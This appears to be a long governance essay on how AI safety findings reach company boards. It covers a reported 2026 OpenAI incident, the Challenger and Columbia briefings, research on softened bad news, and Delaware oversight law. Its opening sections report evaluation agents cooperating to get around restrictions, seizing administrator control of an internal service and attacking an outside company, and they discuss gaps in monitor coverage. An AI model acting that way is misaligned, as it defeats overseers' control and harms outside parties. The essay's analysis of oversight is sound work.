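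Responders found the message board on June 27, but on July 5 the leaders in charge of responding to the outage still didn't know it existed. As far as they knew, the problem was an overloaded service and a security flaw, which a competent team can fix in two days. They didn't know that agents were cooperating to get around their restrictions and would probably try again. The warning seems to have failed because it never got from the people on call to the heads of their own function, not because executives rejected it or directors couldn't understand it.

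The on-call responders' decision may have seemed reasonable. The evaluation tested hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the agents would show what they could do. Responders who traced strange network activity to such a test could easily have concluded that the test was working. OpenAI also has not published how many other alerts its staff handled that week. But the responders could have let the run continue and still told someone more senior. A rule that staff report any unexpected behaviour to a named person the same day would have covered both the May observation and the June alert.

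The restart on July 7 mattered more than the decision to let the June run continue. Evaluations resumed two days after responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI doesn't say who approved the restart or whether it needed approval from anyone above the response team. Many companies let the person on call stop a process in an emergency, because stopping one unnecessarily does little harm. Restarting after a containment failure means accepting a risk, and that decision belongs with someone more senior who has seen everything that earlier responders found.

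OpenAI criticizes itself mildly, writing that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It is still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and evaluation. Not For Private Gain argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and cites an employee's remark to *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The group is an advocate, and nobody in June could have known that the target would be Hugging Face. But OpenAI's dates support the narrower charge that its staff had the necessary information before the restart and didn't connect it.

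### A model nobody planned to release

The incident also exposed a weakness in how results normally reach directors. Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. A committee that reviews models before launch would have had no reason to review this one, and the committee's power to halt a release would not have helped.

The committee had the authority to get involved, because its remit under the restructuring covers the development of models as well as their deployment. But as far as the published rules show, no event before release obliged anyone to tell it what was happening. Nobody outside the company knows whether anyone did. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier containment failures or played any part in the decisions that followed.

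The committee's role after the incident is clearer. Three days after the disclosure, OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Fortune, 2026). Supervising such a review is proper work for directors, but they could have done more good if they had received a one-page note on June 28.

### Thirty minutes to justify carrying on

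In August, OpenAI changed the default for alerts. Its new monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have another 30 minutes to prove that the alert is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as immediate.

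Under the new rule, somebody would have to justify letting the run continue, whereas on June 27 somebody apparently had to justify stopping it. The agents really were probing the network, so the alert was hardly a false positive. The rule could still fail if responders treated an attack as expected behaviour because it happened during a hacking test. OpenAI could prevent that by defining a false positive as an alert about activity that didn't happen, rather than activity with an innocent explanation.

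OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. A company under pressure will be tempted to reduce this monitoring, perhaps by exempting models that seem less capable. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and its monitors were not running on the evaluations that led to the attack. Directors who can't judge the monitoring software can still ask which runs it doesn't cover.

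The published procedure gives technical teams the right to stop a run but has no step for telling an executive or a director that they have done so. Two later developments may help close that gap. In mid-September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was rolling out a new process for raising safety issues internally. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

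The second proposal matters more for directors because it requires somebody to write down, at a fixed point long before release, why it is safe to continue. A company could send that document to its risk committee with little extra work. OpenAI describes the guidelines as initial and is still working on a framework to put them into practice.

### Who ordered the August pause

OpenAI also slowed the training of its models that summer, which is a useful test of how much outsiders can learn about a board's role. On the night of August 6, the company concluded from several days of evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. It said so publicly the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

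On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers used smaller runs to check the safeguards and study the models' behavior. The company said the new security work had involved "great cost and delays". According to Not For Private Gain, the large run restarted on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

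So a technical result changed the company's plans within weeks, at real cost. But neither August post mentions the board or its committee. Both say that "we" paused the work, which could mean that the committee demanded the pause, approved a proposal from management, or heard about it afterwards. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level, and gives the committee oversight of decisions about safeguards. These published rules make it likely that someone consulted the committee, but they don't show that it happened.

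Kolter testified in May, so the two formal delays he described must have concerned earlier models, and his testimony can't settle the matter. It is also unclear whether the committee's approval right covers a training run. The commitments give the committee a say over actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines the phrase.

If executives ordered the pause unprompted, that is to their credit, but it doesn't show what the directors would have done if the executives had refused. The restart is the better test of oversight. OpenAI had said it wanted more evidence of alignment (that the models would behave as intended) before going ahead with the large run. Ten days later, somebody decided the evidence was sufficient. A director would want to know who made that decision, what they had seen, and whether anyone who had worked on the evidence disagreed.

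### Three dismissed researchers write to the directors

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, including Korbak, who was the technical contact for METR, an outside organization examining the incident. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company accused the three of a "breach of trust". OpenAI defended the dismissals after the researchers accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

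Korbak, Wang and Balesni disputed OpenAI's accusation in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They explain in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they chose these recipients because those bodies are responsible for overseeing safety at the company. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement.

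Korbak says the investigation had no precedent and required working closely with outsiders while the company was still making up its policies. Balesni says he was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning open to monitoring, and that he checked with his managers before sharing anything. Wang describes having access to an executive's email for recruiting, asking the company to remove it when it was no longer needed, and reporting a sensitive message within minutes of opening it by accident. All three deny leaking to the press.

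Outsiders can't judge between the two accounts. OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its accusation, and the researchers have an interest in how people see them. Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule in good faith, particularly when the rule is new or unclear, and a company can enforce a real rule in a way that frightens other employees.

The letter contains some evidence that at least one researcher below executive level was talking to directors. Balesni says that he did his work "in coordination and discussion with board members" and senior executives, and understood that senior people supported it. The letter also mentions a rumour about sharing a "board-level memo". Korbak and colleagues say that nobody at the company ever raised this with them, and they believe the rumour rests on a mistaken assumption.

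These events show how fragile informal access to directors is, though not that OpenAI punished anyone for warning the board. The letter answers allegations about leaks, contact with outsiders and access to an executive's email, and doesn't describe an alarming test result that executives refused to pass on. A researcher may talk to a director for months with everyone's apparent approval and still not know which documents they are allowed to discuss, or whether executives will change their minds. When OpenAI promised in 2024 that the committee would have regular contact with "representatives" of the safety teams, it didn't say who would choose them. If managers do, the committee may hear mainly from people whom managers trust to be tactful.

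Even if the dismissals were fair, they could discourage future warnings. Korbak et al. write that former colleagues are now afraid to speak and that staff can't tell where the limits are. These are only their impressions, and OpenAI may disagree, but the directors could check by meeting privately with the remaining safety staff and asking what each would do with a result that an executive didn't want to hear. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Employees need equally clear rules for approaching directors, and those are easier to write because the information never leaves the company. Legal protection for whistleblowers also matters, but an employee who has to rely on it is already in a dispute with the company.

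### What the public record leaves out

Board papers are confidential for good reason. A paper on a model's hacking ability may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and directors speak more freely when they don't expect to be quoted in the press. Almost everything outsiders know about how results reach the board therefore comes from documents that companies chose to publish, court testimony, or people who have fallen out with the company. These sources overrepresent formal rules and public quarrels, and they probably omit warnings that a committee received promptly and handled well.

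The committee's absence from a public calendar is therefore not evidence that it did nothing. Somebody may have called Kolter on June 27, or he may have heard about the agents a month later. The documents that would show what the committee was entitled to hear are also private. Not For Private Gain lists the contract behind the committee's approval right, the board resolution that defines its authority, and the agreement under which the corporation gives it staff and other resources.

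A company could reveal much without publishing board papers. The group has asked OpenAI to state how it kept the committee informed during the incidents, what the committee did in response, and when it has required safeguards or delayed a model. None of this requires technical detail that would help an attacker. On joining the committee, Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Disclosing the dates when directors learned of a containment failure would be a reasonable start.

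Directors can ask management for a calendar like the one above for any recent incident, without waiting for publication. It should have a row for each person who learned of the incident and a final row for the directors themselves. If it shows that eight days passed between an engineer's discovery and a department head learning of it, the directors know which delay to ask about, even if they lack the technical training to understand the discovery.

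### A route for the invented result

The invented company can avoid some of these failures by deciding beforehand what each person must and must not do with a result.

| Person | Must | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Send the first note to the chief executive and the committee chair together, within 24 hours | Wait until colleagues agree on what the result means |
| Head of safety | Add a separate, signed comment if the note needs context | Edit the note or hold it back |
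| Person on call | Stop any run in which the model tries to leave the test range, and telephone the chief executive and the chair within an hour | Restart the run |
| Chief executive | Read the full record of earlier alerts before approving a restart, and give the chair the reasons in writing | Restart a run on the grounds that staff have patched the fault |
| Committee chair | Acknowledge each note, forward it to the other members, and speak to the testers without executives present | Rely only on management's summary |

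The chief executive sees the note at the same time as the chair, so nobody is going behind management's back. Executives may still object that this lets junior staff go over their heads and fills the chair's inbox with trivia. The first objection is partly right, because a director who reacts to a result before anyone has explained it can cause a lot of confusion, so the head of safety can add a comment.

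The number of notes depends on which events trigger them. A large company may handle thousands of security alerts, too many to send to a director. The invented company sends notes only about crossed thresholds and the other events on its written list, such as a confirmed attempt by a model to leave its test range. A similar rule at OpenAI would have produced perhaps three notes between late May and early July. The first might have seemed trivial to a director on its own. By the third, the chair would have had all of them in one place and could have asked why evaluations were about to resume.

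## Why bad news is softened or disbelieved on the way up

The invented company's rules require a tester to send the first note within 24 hours, but they can't ensure that the tester writes it plainly or that the committee chair believes it. Psychologists and management scholars have studied why people hold back bad news, and other researchers have studied why managers ignore it.

### Keeping mum

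In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published an experiment in which students learned that another participant, Glen, had received a phone call with either good or bad news. Those who heard the news was good tended to tell him so, while those who heard it was bad were more likely to say only that someone had called. Rosen and Tesser named this reluctance the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* explains that they wanted to rule out other motives, such as an expected punishment or earlier dealings with the recipient. According to Vaswani (2014), a student's summary of the experiment, all but one participant passed on the message once Glen prompted them. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that a director who asks directly may hear things that nobody volunteered.

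People can be reluctant to pass on bad news even when they never meet the recipient. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an experiment in which researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. In every city except Madrid, people who found the cards returned more of those with good news than of those with bad news, but only when the message was important.

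Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked 360 American students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam result and that the friend then asked about it in person, by text or by e-mail. Among the 309 who correctly remembered which of these the friend had used, average reluctance to share the result was 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. The way the friend asked made no difference. Reluctance depended mostly on fear of distressing the friend and only slightly on fear of blame. Staff probably worry less about a director's feelings, so the motives may differ at work.

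Dibble also cites a 1999 experiment by Sussman and Sproull, in which people who delivered bad news by e-mail gave it more fully and with less distortion than those who delivered it in person. A written note may therefore improve what a tester says without making the tester more willing to say it, which is one reason to make the first note compulsory.

### What employees leave unsaid

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for MBAs. Thirty-four (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they considered important. The most common subject was a colleague's or boss's poor performance (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%). A man at a nonprofit said, "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything."

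The interviewees could give several reasons for their silence. The right-hand column below shows how each might occur to a tester at the invented company.

| Fear or belief | Share of the 40 | What the tester might think |
|---|---|---|
| Others will see me as a complainer or troublemaker | 30% | "I'll be the person who always wants to delay" |
| I will damage a relationship I need | 27.5% | "The product team will stop showing me early versions" |
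| It won't change anything | 25% | "They'll release it in three weeks whatever I write" |
| I could lose my job or a promotion | 22.5% | "My review is next month" |
| I will hurt or embarrass someone else | 20% | "My manager has already told the chief executive that the model is fine" |

Almost a third also mentioned their own inexperience or low rank. The usual remedy for frightened employees is protection from dismissal, but that addresses only the fourth row and does little for a tester who expects colleagues to stop co-operating.

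Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. An executive who hears nothing from a team of five therefore can't assume that all five think all is well. The sample was small, and the interviewees had volunteered for a study about speaking up, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But later research is consistent with these findings. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, which found that people who felt powerless were more likely to stay silent. The effect was weaker when they thought their supervisor was open to hearing from them.

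### Green reports on failing projects

A report that leaves out the worst part is harder to notice than a missing report. The best evidence on such reports comes from software projects, where staff regularly tell executives whether work is on schedule. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) reviews about fifteen earlier studies. One line of work, based on a few risk experts and 56 project managers, suggested that 60% of status reports on high-risk projects were biased, with twice as many too optimistic as too pessimistic. These figures come from a simulation based on the managers' opinions, since nobody had checked the reports against the projects. Other studies in the review found more misreporting among people with high career ambitions and in workplaces where self-interest dominated.

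Keil and colleagues then studied nine projects in a US state government, overseen by a board that could cut off their funding. When the study began, the board rated eight of the projects green, meaning routine. The researchers interviewed 95 people and found misreporting in eight of the nine projects.

Much of the misreporting involved no outright lie. Managers on one project answered only the questions that auditors asked, and called this "self-censoring". On another, managers reported delays without explaining them, and the state paid out half the supplier's budget when the supplier had delivered a tenth of the functions. A third team reported incomplete work as complete and moved the rest into a "phase 2" that the auditors weren't watching.

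Closer auditing could make misreporting worse. Staff who thought the auditors unfair became more guarded, the auditors took this for deceit or incompetence and asked for more, and staff became even more guarded. The one project without misreporting was also under close scrutiny, but its managers had agreed with the auditors on what the reports should contain. A single case can't prove that this agreement prevented misreporting. The study also had no comparison group of unaudited projects, which might have misreported even more.

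The invented result could be softened in the same way. A tester writes, "The model completed six of ten intrusion exercises, above our threshold of half, and nobody has tested the safeguards." The team leader shortens this to "The model reached the cyber threshold in an artificial setting; safeguards testing is planned." An executive's summary for the board reads, "Cyber evaluation complete, safeguards on schedule." Each writer could defend the change as good editing, but a director who reads only the last version won't learn that there was a threshold.

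### The deaf effect

Plain warnings can fail too. Keil and Daniel Robey interviewed auditors of software projects around 2000 and repeatedly heard of managers who received a clear report of serious trouble and carried on. They called this the deaf effect. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), by Michael Cuellar, Keil and Roy Johnson, described the first laboratory test of it. Participants who considered the auditor credible were more likely to think the report relevant, and those who thought it relevant were more willing to stop the project. The auditor's gender also affected how relevant the report seemed.

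*A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) describes a second experiment, in which 105 undergraduates played a project leader who had just received a report of serious problems. Senior management was pressing for launch, and the students had to either put the system into use or hold it for more testing. Cuellar varied whether the person reporting the problems was credible and whether reporting them was part of that person's job. The warning seemed more relevant to students when the person was credible and when reporting was part of the job. The students' own sense of the risk also made it seem more relevant. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) likewise reports that people tended to ignore a messenger who lacked credibility or had no formal duty to report. The men in that study saw less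 risk than the women and were more likely to ignore the warning.

At an AI company, the first person to notice something strange may be an engineer on call whose job is to keep the servers running. The board might take the same observation more seriously if it came from someone whose job description includes warning them. A company can add that duty to a job description at almost no cost.

A decision maker's response to a warning also depends on their relationship with the messenger. *Collaborative Partner or Opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016) reports two experiments in which the warning came from either a partner or an opponent. People who heard it from a partner thought it more relevant, saw a higher risk and were less willing to continue the project. The difference was larger when they felt they had a lot of control over it, and smaller when the researchers described the outcomes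 as losses instead of gains.

A safety team should be friendlier to executives, up to a point. But these experiments held the warning constant, so they did not test whether a closer relationship would lead a tester to soften it. In a real company, a tester who values being a partner has one more relationship to protect, and damaging relationships was the second most common fear in Milliken's interviews. The safest arrangement is probably for the tester to help the product team all year but have no choice about what goes in the note.

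Most participants in this research were students playing a role, with no money or career at stake. *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (Cuellar, 2009) added a case study to three laboratory experiments and found that decision makers were also more likely to ignore warnings when they had an illusion of control or thought the setting highly political. Both conditions seem at least as likely among board members as among students.

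### The Challenger teleconference

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. According to the teaching case *NASA Virtue Ethics* (2020), Roger Boisjoly, the seal expert at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, alerted management to the problem as early as January 1985, and several flights went ahead without a fix. In July he wrote in a memo that the company risked losing a flight and the launch pad with it. Patel and Sarin, in *Roger Boisjoly*, record that he was also asked to soften the urgency of the problem.

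On the evening before the Challenger launch, forecasters predicted unusual cold, and the engineers expected the O-rings to be at about 29°F (−2°C). In a teleconference with NASA, they recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far. They presented 13 charts, most of them prepared that afternoon. They argued that cold rubber hardens and springs back into the gap more slowly. Their evidence from earlier flights was mainly that the 53°F launch had let the most soot past the first ring. But the charts also showed that gas had got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. NASA's managers argued that if this happened in warm weather too, the data didn't show that cold was the cause.

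NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Another NASA official said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he would not launch against it. Normally a contractor had to show that its hardware was ready to fly. Boisjoly later testified that this time "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it wasn't. The engineers could not do that, because nobody had launched a shuttle in such cold before.

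Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, made their case again and got no response. A senior executive then told the vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. When the call resumed, Thiokol told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and recommended launching. GlobalSpec reports that Boisjoly called this a reversal "without one shred of supporting data". He wrote in his notebook that he hoped the launch would not end in catastrophe.

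The presidential commission that investigated the accident also found that the NASA officials who gave final approval for the launch didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against it, or that its engineers still objected. Managers at Mulloy's level had treated the matter as settled. Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, had refused to sign the new recommendation, so his superiors in Utah signed it. The officials who could have stopped the launch never learned of his refusal.

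The burden of proof could easily shift in the same way at the invented company. The company requires tested safeguards before it releases a model above the threshold. If an executive asks the testers to prove that the model could break into a real company, they will fail, because they have tried it only on a practice network. The committee chair should notice that the question has changed and ask who has shown that the safeguards work.

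### The dispute over the charts

Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that the engineers had the right conclusion but presented it too badly to persuade anyone. None of their 13 charts showed temperature and damage together for every flight. The charts also left out the flights with no damage, which turn out to be the most informative.

NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 earlier flights and could inspect the joints. All four flights launched below 65°F had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage by chance only about 0.4% of the time (35 in 8,855). This overstates the case a little, because the 65°F dividing line was chosen after the data were known. Even so, the figures are a strong answer to the point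 about the 75°F flight.

AskTog, a website on software design, takes Tufte's criticism furthest, asserting that his slide "would have saved the astronauts", which nobody can know. Boisjoly co-wrote a reply to Tufte, *Representation and Misrepresentation* (Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues, 1996, updated 2002), which argues that Tufte misread both what the engineers knew and what they were claiming. The engineers were worried about gas blowing past the rings, but Tufte's scale of damage combined this with erosion, a different problem. His chart also mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures. The engineers had asked for the data they needed to explain the bad flight of January 1985 but had not received it. They argued that 29°F was far outside all their experience, and that this was reason enough not to launch.

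Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but he also knew better than Tufte what was available that night. His reply argues convincingly that engineers who had an afternoon to prepare, incomplete data and a sound recommendation did not cause the accident by drawing poor charts. Tufte's practical advice is still useful, because a complete table of flights would have made it harder for the managers to call the evidence inconclusive, though they might have found another reason to launch.

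Testers reporting a capability result should show every run, including failures and runs where nothing happened, and state the limits of their experience. If they have never tested the model against a defended network, they should report that as part of the evidence before an executive uses the gap as a reason to go ahead.

### One slide about Columbia

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during launch. While the crew was in orbit, engineers at Boeing assessed the damage and briefed NASA's managers with slides. The shuttle broke up during its return on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board included Tufte's analysis of one slide in its report.

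The slide's title was "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which meant that a computer model had predicted more damage than small test pieces of foam had caused. A busy manager would probably have taken it as reassurance about the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The text below was arranged in several levels of bullets, in shrinking type. The statement that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database" appeared near the bottom, and the last line compared the estimated volume of the foam, 1,920 cubic inches, with 3 cubic inches in the test.

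The piece that hit the wing was about 640 times as large as the test pieces, so the slide's reassuring title was based on tests that gave almost no information about a piece that size. Readers could discover the difference in size only by finding two numbers in the smallest type and dividing one by the other. The words "significant" and "significantly" appeared five times on the slide, referring once to a model's error, once to damage that could kill the crew, and once to the 640-fold difference.

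The investigators of the Columbia accident concluded that a senior manager could easily read the engineers' slide about the foam strike without realising that it concerned a threat to life. The engineers gave their result the most prominent place on the slide and disclosed the reason it didn't apply in the least prominent. Managers could have understood a title such as "The foam was 640 times larger than anything we have tested" without any technical knowledge. Even so, a better slide might not have saved the crew, because managers had already cancelled a request for photographs of the wing, and a rescue would have been difficult.

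A slide about the invented model could go wrong in the same way. It might be titled "Testing indicates limits to autonomous intrusion", list the four failed exercises first, and end with "score above threshold (6/10 vs 5/10)" in small type.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 274 years and expected to lose one.

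In one meeting, Feynman asked three engineers and their manager, who all worked on the main engines, to write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. Two engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200, and the third's was 1 in 300. The manager first wrote that the risk could not be quantified. When Feynman pressed him, he gave 1 in 100,000, which was at least 300 times lower than any of the engineers' estimates.

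The shuttle eventually flew 135 times and two flights ended in disaster, so the engineers' risk estimate was clearly much closer. If the true risk had been 1 in 100 per flight, the probability of two or more losses would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

Feynman found that NASA had started from the assumption that a vehicle with people aboard must be very reliable, so its managers may not have reached their figure by cutting the engineers' figure a thousandfold. Some may never have asked for an engineer's estimate. But small reductions can also add up. If the invented company's middle estimate for beating a working security team is 30%, and three people in turn each cut it by a third to avoid sounding alarmist, the board will hear about 9%. In both cases, the remedy is to give directors the original estimates, with the job of each person who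 made them.

### When staff overstate

Pressure can also push staff to exaggerate. Directors have limited time, and testers compete for it with people worried about lawsuits, hiring and the next round of funding. If everyone else marks their item red, a tester who honestly marks one amber may not get on the agenda. In the simulation that Keil and colleagues cite, a fifth of reports on risky projects were too pessimistic. Such reports can help a project manager lower expectations or make the case for more staff.

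Directors who suspect that estimates are inflated may start to discount all of them. If they silently halve every estimate, a tester who reports 30% will leave them believing 15%, and a tester who wants them to believe 30% has to write 60%. Once directors discover this inflation, they will discount more heavily, and they will underrate honest testers' estimates the most.

Staff may also be tempted to use a vivid demonstration. In a 1980 experiment, Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett showed people a videotaped interview with a prison guard who was either humane or brutal. The interview changed viewers' opinions of guards in general, even when the researchers had told them that this guard was not typical. A recording of the model's fastest break-in could mislead a board in the same way, even with a caption saying "best of ten runs". The evidence is mixed, however, as Taylor and Thompson's 1982 review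 found little support for the common belief that vivid information persuades better than dull information. Staff can still use a recording to explain what an intrusion looks like, but they should show a failed run beside it.

Some staff also have a stake in the outcome. An alarming result can bring a safety team more money, an outside testing firm another contract, or a researcher a well-known paper. Many of the same people own shares in the company, which gives them a reason to hope for a release. Directors can't work out how biased a report is from a list of motives, especially when the motives conflict, but they can ask for evidence that would be the same whoever presented it, such as the score, the threshold and the number of attempts.

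### Remedies and how well anyone has tested them

The most obvious remedy is to give directors direct access to technical staff. In Carrier Management (2014), one of the researchers on status reporting advises executives to ask people at different levels who are close to the project for their opinions. This advice follows from the studies of softened reports, but nobody seems to have tested it by comparing companies whose testers can reach the board with similar companies whose testers can't. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* adds that executives often ignore the bad news they do get. The state government's experience also suggests that staff may treat extra scrutiny as an attack. If the committee chair meets the testers only after something has gone wrong, they will probably be as guarded as the software teams were. Regular meetings, with an agreed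 list of what each note should contain, would be closer to the practice of the one project in that study that reported honestly.

The evidence for recording dissent comes mostly from accidents. After Columbia, NASA adopted formal procedures for engineers to register a disagreement and take it to a higher level. McDonald's refusal to sign supports that decision, but an accident can show only that a safeguard was missing, not how often it would have worked. Dissenting in writing also puts people at risk of being labeled, which Milliken's interviewees feared most. The company can reduce that risk by asking every tester for a signed estimate, so that nobody has to volunteer to be the dissenter.

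Researchers have tested the named challenger, or devil's advocate, more thoroughly. In a 1986 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, MBA students analysed a business case in groups. Groups in which some members had to attack the others' proposal made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and with one another. This is fairly good evidence that assigned criticism helps with a classroom problem, but weaker evidence that it would help a board facing a release date.

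A person who really disagrees may be more useful than one assigned to disagree. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found in 2001 that groups with a genuine dissenter produced more and better ideas than groups with a devil's advocate. People may find it easier to dismiss an objection when they know the speaker was told to make it.

One tester at the invented company already dissents, having put the model's chance of succeeding against a working security team at 70% when the middle estimate was 30%. On the day 3 call, the chair should ask that tester to speak first and the tester who wrote 10% to speak second, before any executive gives a view. If all five had agreed, the chair would have had to appoint someone to argue the other side.

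## How boards oversee severe risks

The chair of the invented company's risk committee can ask the dissenting tester to speak first on day 3 only because the company already has that committee and a rule that sends it the testers' notes. Some boards in other industries have had no such committee or reporting rule for the danger most likely to ruin their companies. In the United States, the legal minimum for board oversight comes mainly from court cases in Delaware, the legal home of two-thirds of the Fortune 500, as well as Anthropic and the corporation that runs OpenAI's business. Bank regulators go much further and describe in detail what information directors should receive and how often.

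### The duty to find out

Directors' duty of oversight is called the Caremark duty, after a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after federal investigators accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 William Allen, who headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, approved a settlement and explained in his opinion that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing them the information they need. They don't have to know what every employee is doing, and they are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure, such as making no attempt to set up a system.

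The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), holding that directors breach it if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. The case concerned a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees hadn't reported suspicious transactions. The directors won because they had set up a system and had no reason to think it was failing.

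The court also classed a breach as disloyalty, so a company can't excuse its directors in advance from paying damages for it, as Delaware allows for carelessness. This classification also means that a stockholder has to show bad faith. Even gross negligence isn't enough, according to Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm that advises boards, because the directors must have known they were not doing their duty. The stockholder usually sues on the company's behalf, so any money goes to the company and not to the people the company harmed.

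### Listeria at an ice cream maker

Blue Bell Creameries makes almost nothing but ice cream. In early 2015, listeria in its products killed three people. The company recalled all its products, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A stockholder, Jack Marchand, obtained the minutes of its board meetings and compared them with what managers had known at the time. The Delaware Supreme Court describes the comparison in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019).

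| When | What managers knew | What the board's minutes record |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Five positive listeria tests during 2013; an outside laboratory had just reported two more positive results | Nothing about listeria |
| April 2014 | More positive tests, and other bacteria far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations and "a good report" from a Texas environmental regulator |
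| September 2014 | Positive tests were continuing, and reached ten for the year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| February 19, 2015 | Texas health officials had found listeria in Blue Bell samples six days earlier | Nothing about listeria |
| February 25, 2015 | The company had begun a limited recall two days earlier | The first discussion of the problem |

Even then, the directors left the response to management. A month later, after health officials linked the products to infections in Kansas, the board passed a resolution supporting the chief executive and the employees. The company recalled all its products on April 20.

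The directors argued that Blue Bell had followed food safety regulations, given employees sanitation manuals and paid for audits, and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. A lower court accepted this, holding that Marchand's real complaint was that the company's controls had worked badly, which isn't grounds for such a claim. The Supreme Court disagreed because those controls gave information to managers, and nothing required the managers to pass it on to the board. No committee dealt with food safety, and the board set aside no regular time to discuss it. Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, observed that managers touch on operations at almost every board meeting, so the duty would mean nothing if such a briefing satisfied it.

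The court was deciding only whether the case could continue, so it had to accept Marchand's account where it was plausible. On that account, the board learned of the good audit and the regulator's good report, but not of the positive tests. A director who read only the minutes would have had some evidence that the plants were clean.

Strine called food safety "mission critical" for a company that sells one kind of product. An AI company that earns most of its money from a few models is in a similar position if one of them might help criminals attack hospitals. A court could still treat the AI company differently, because selling contaminated food is illegal, while building a model that is good at hacking generally isn't.

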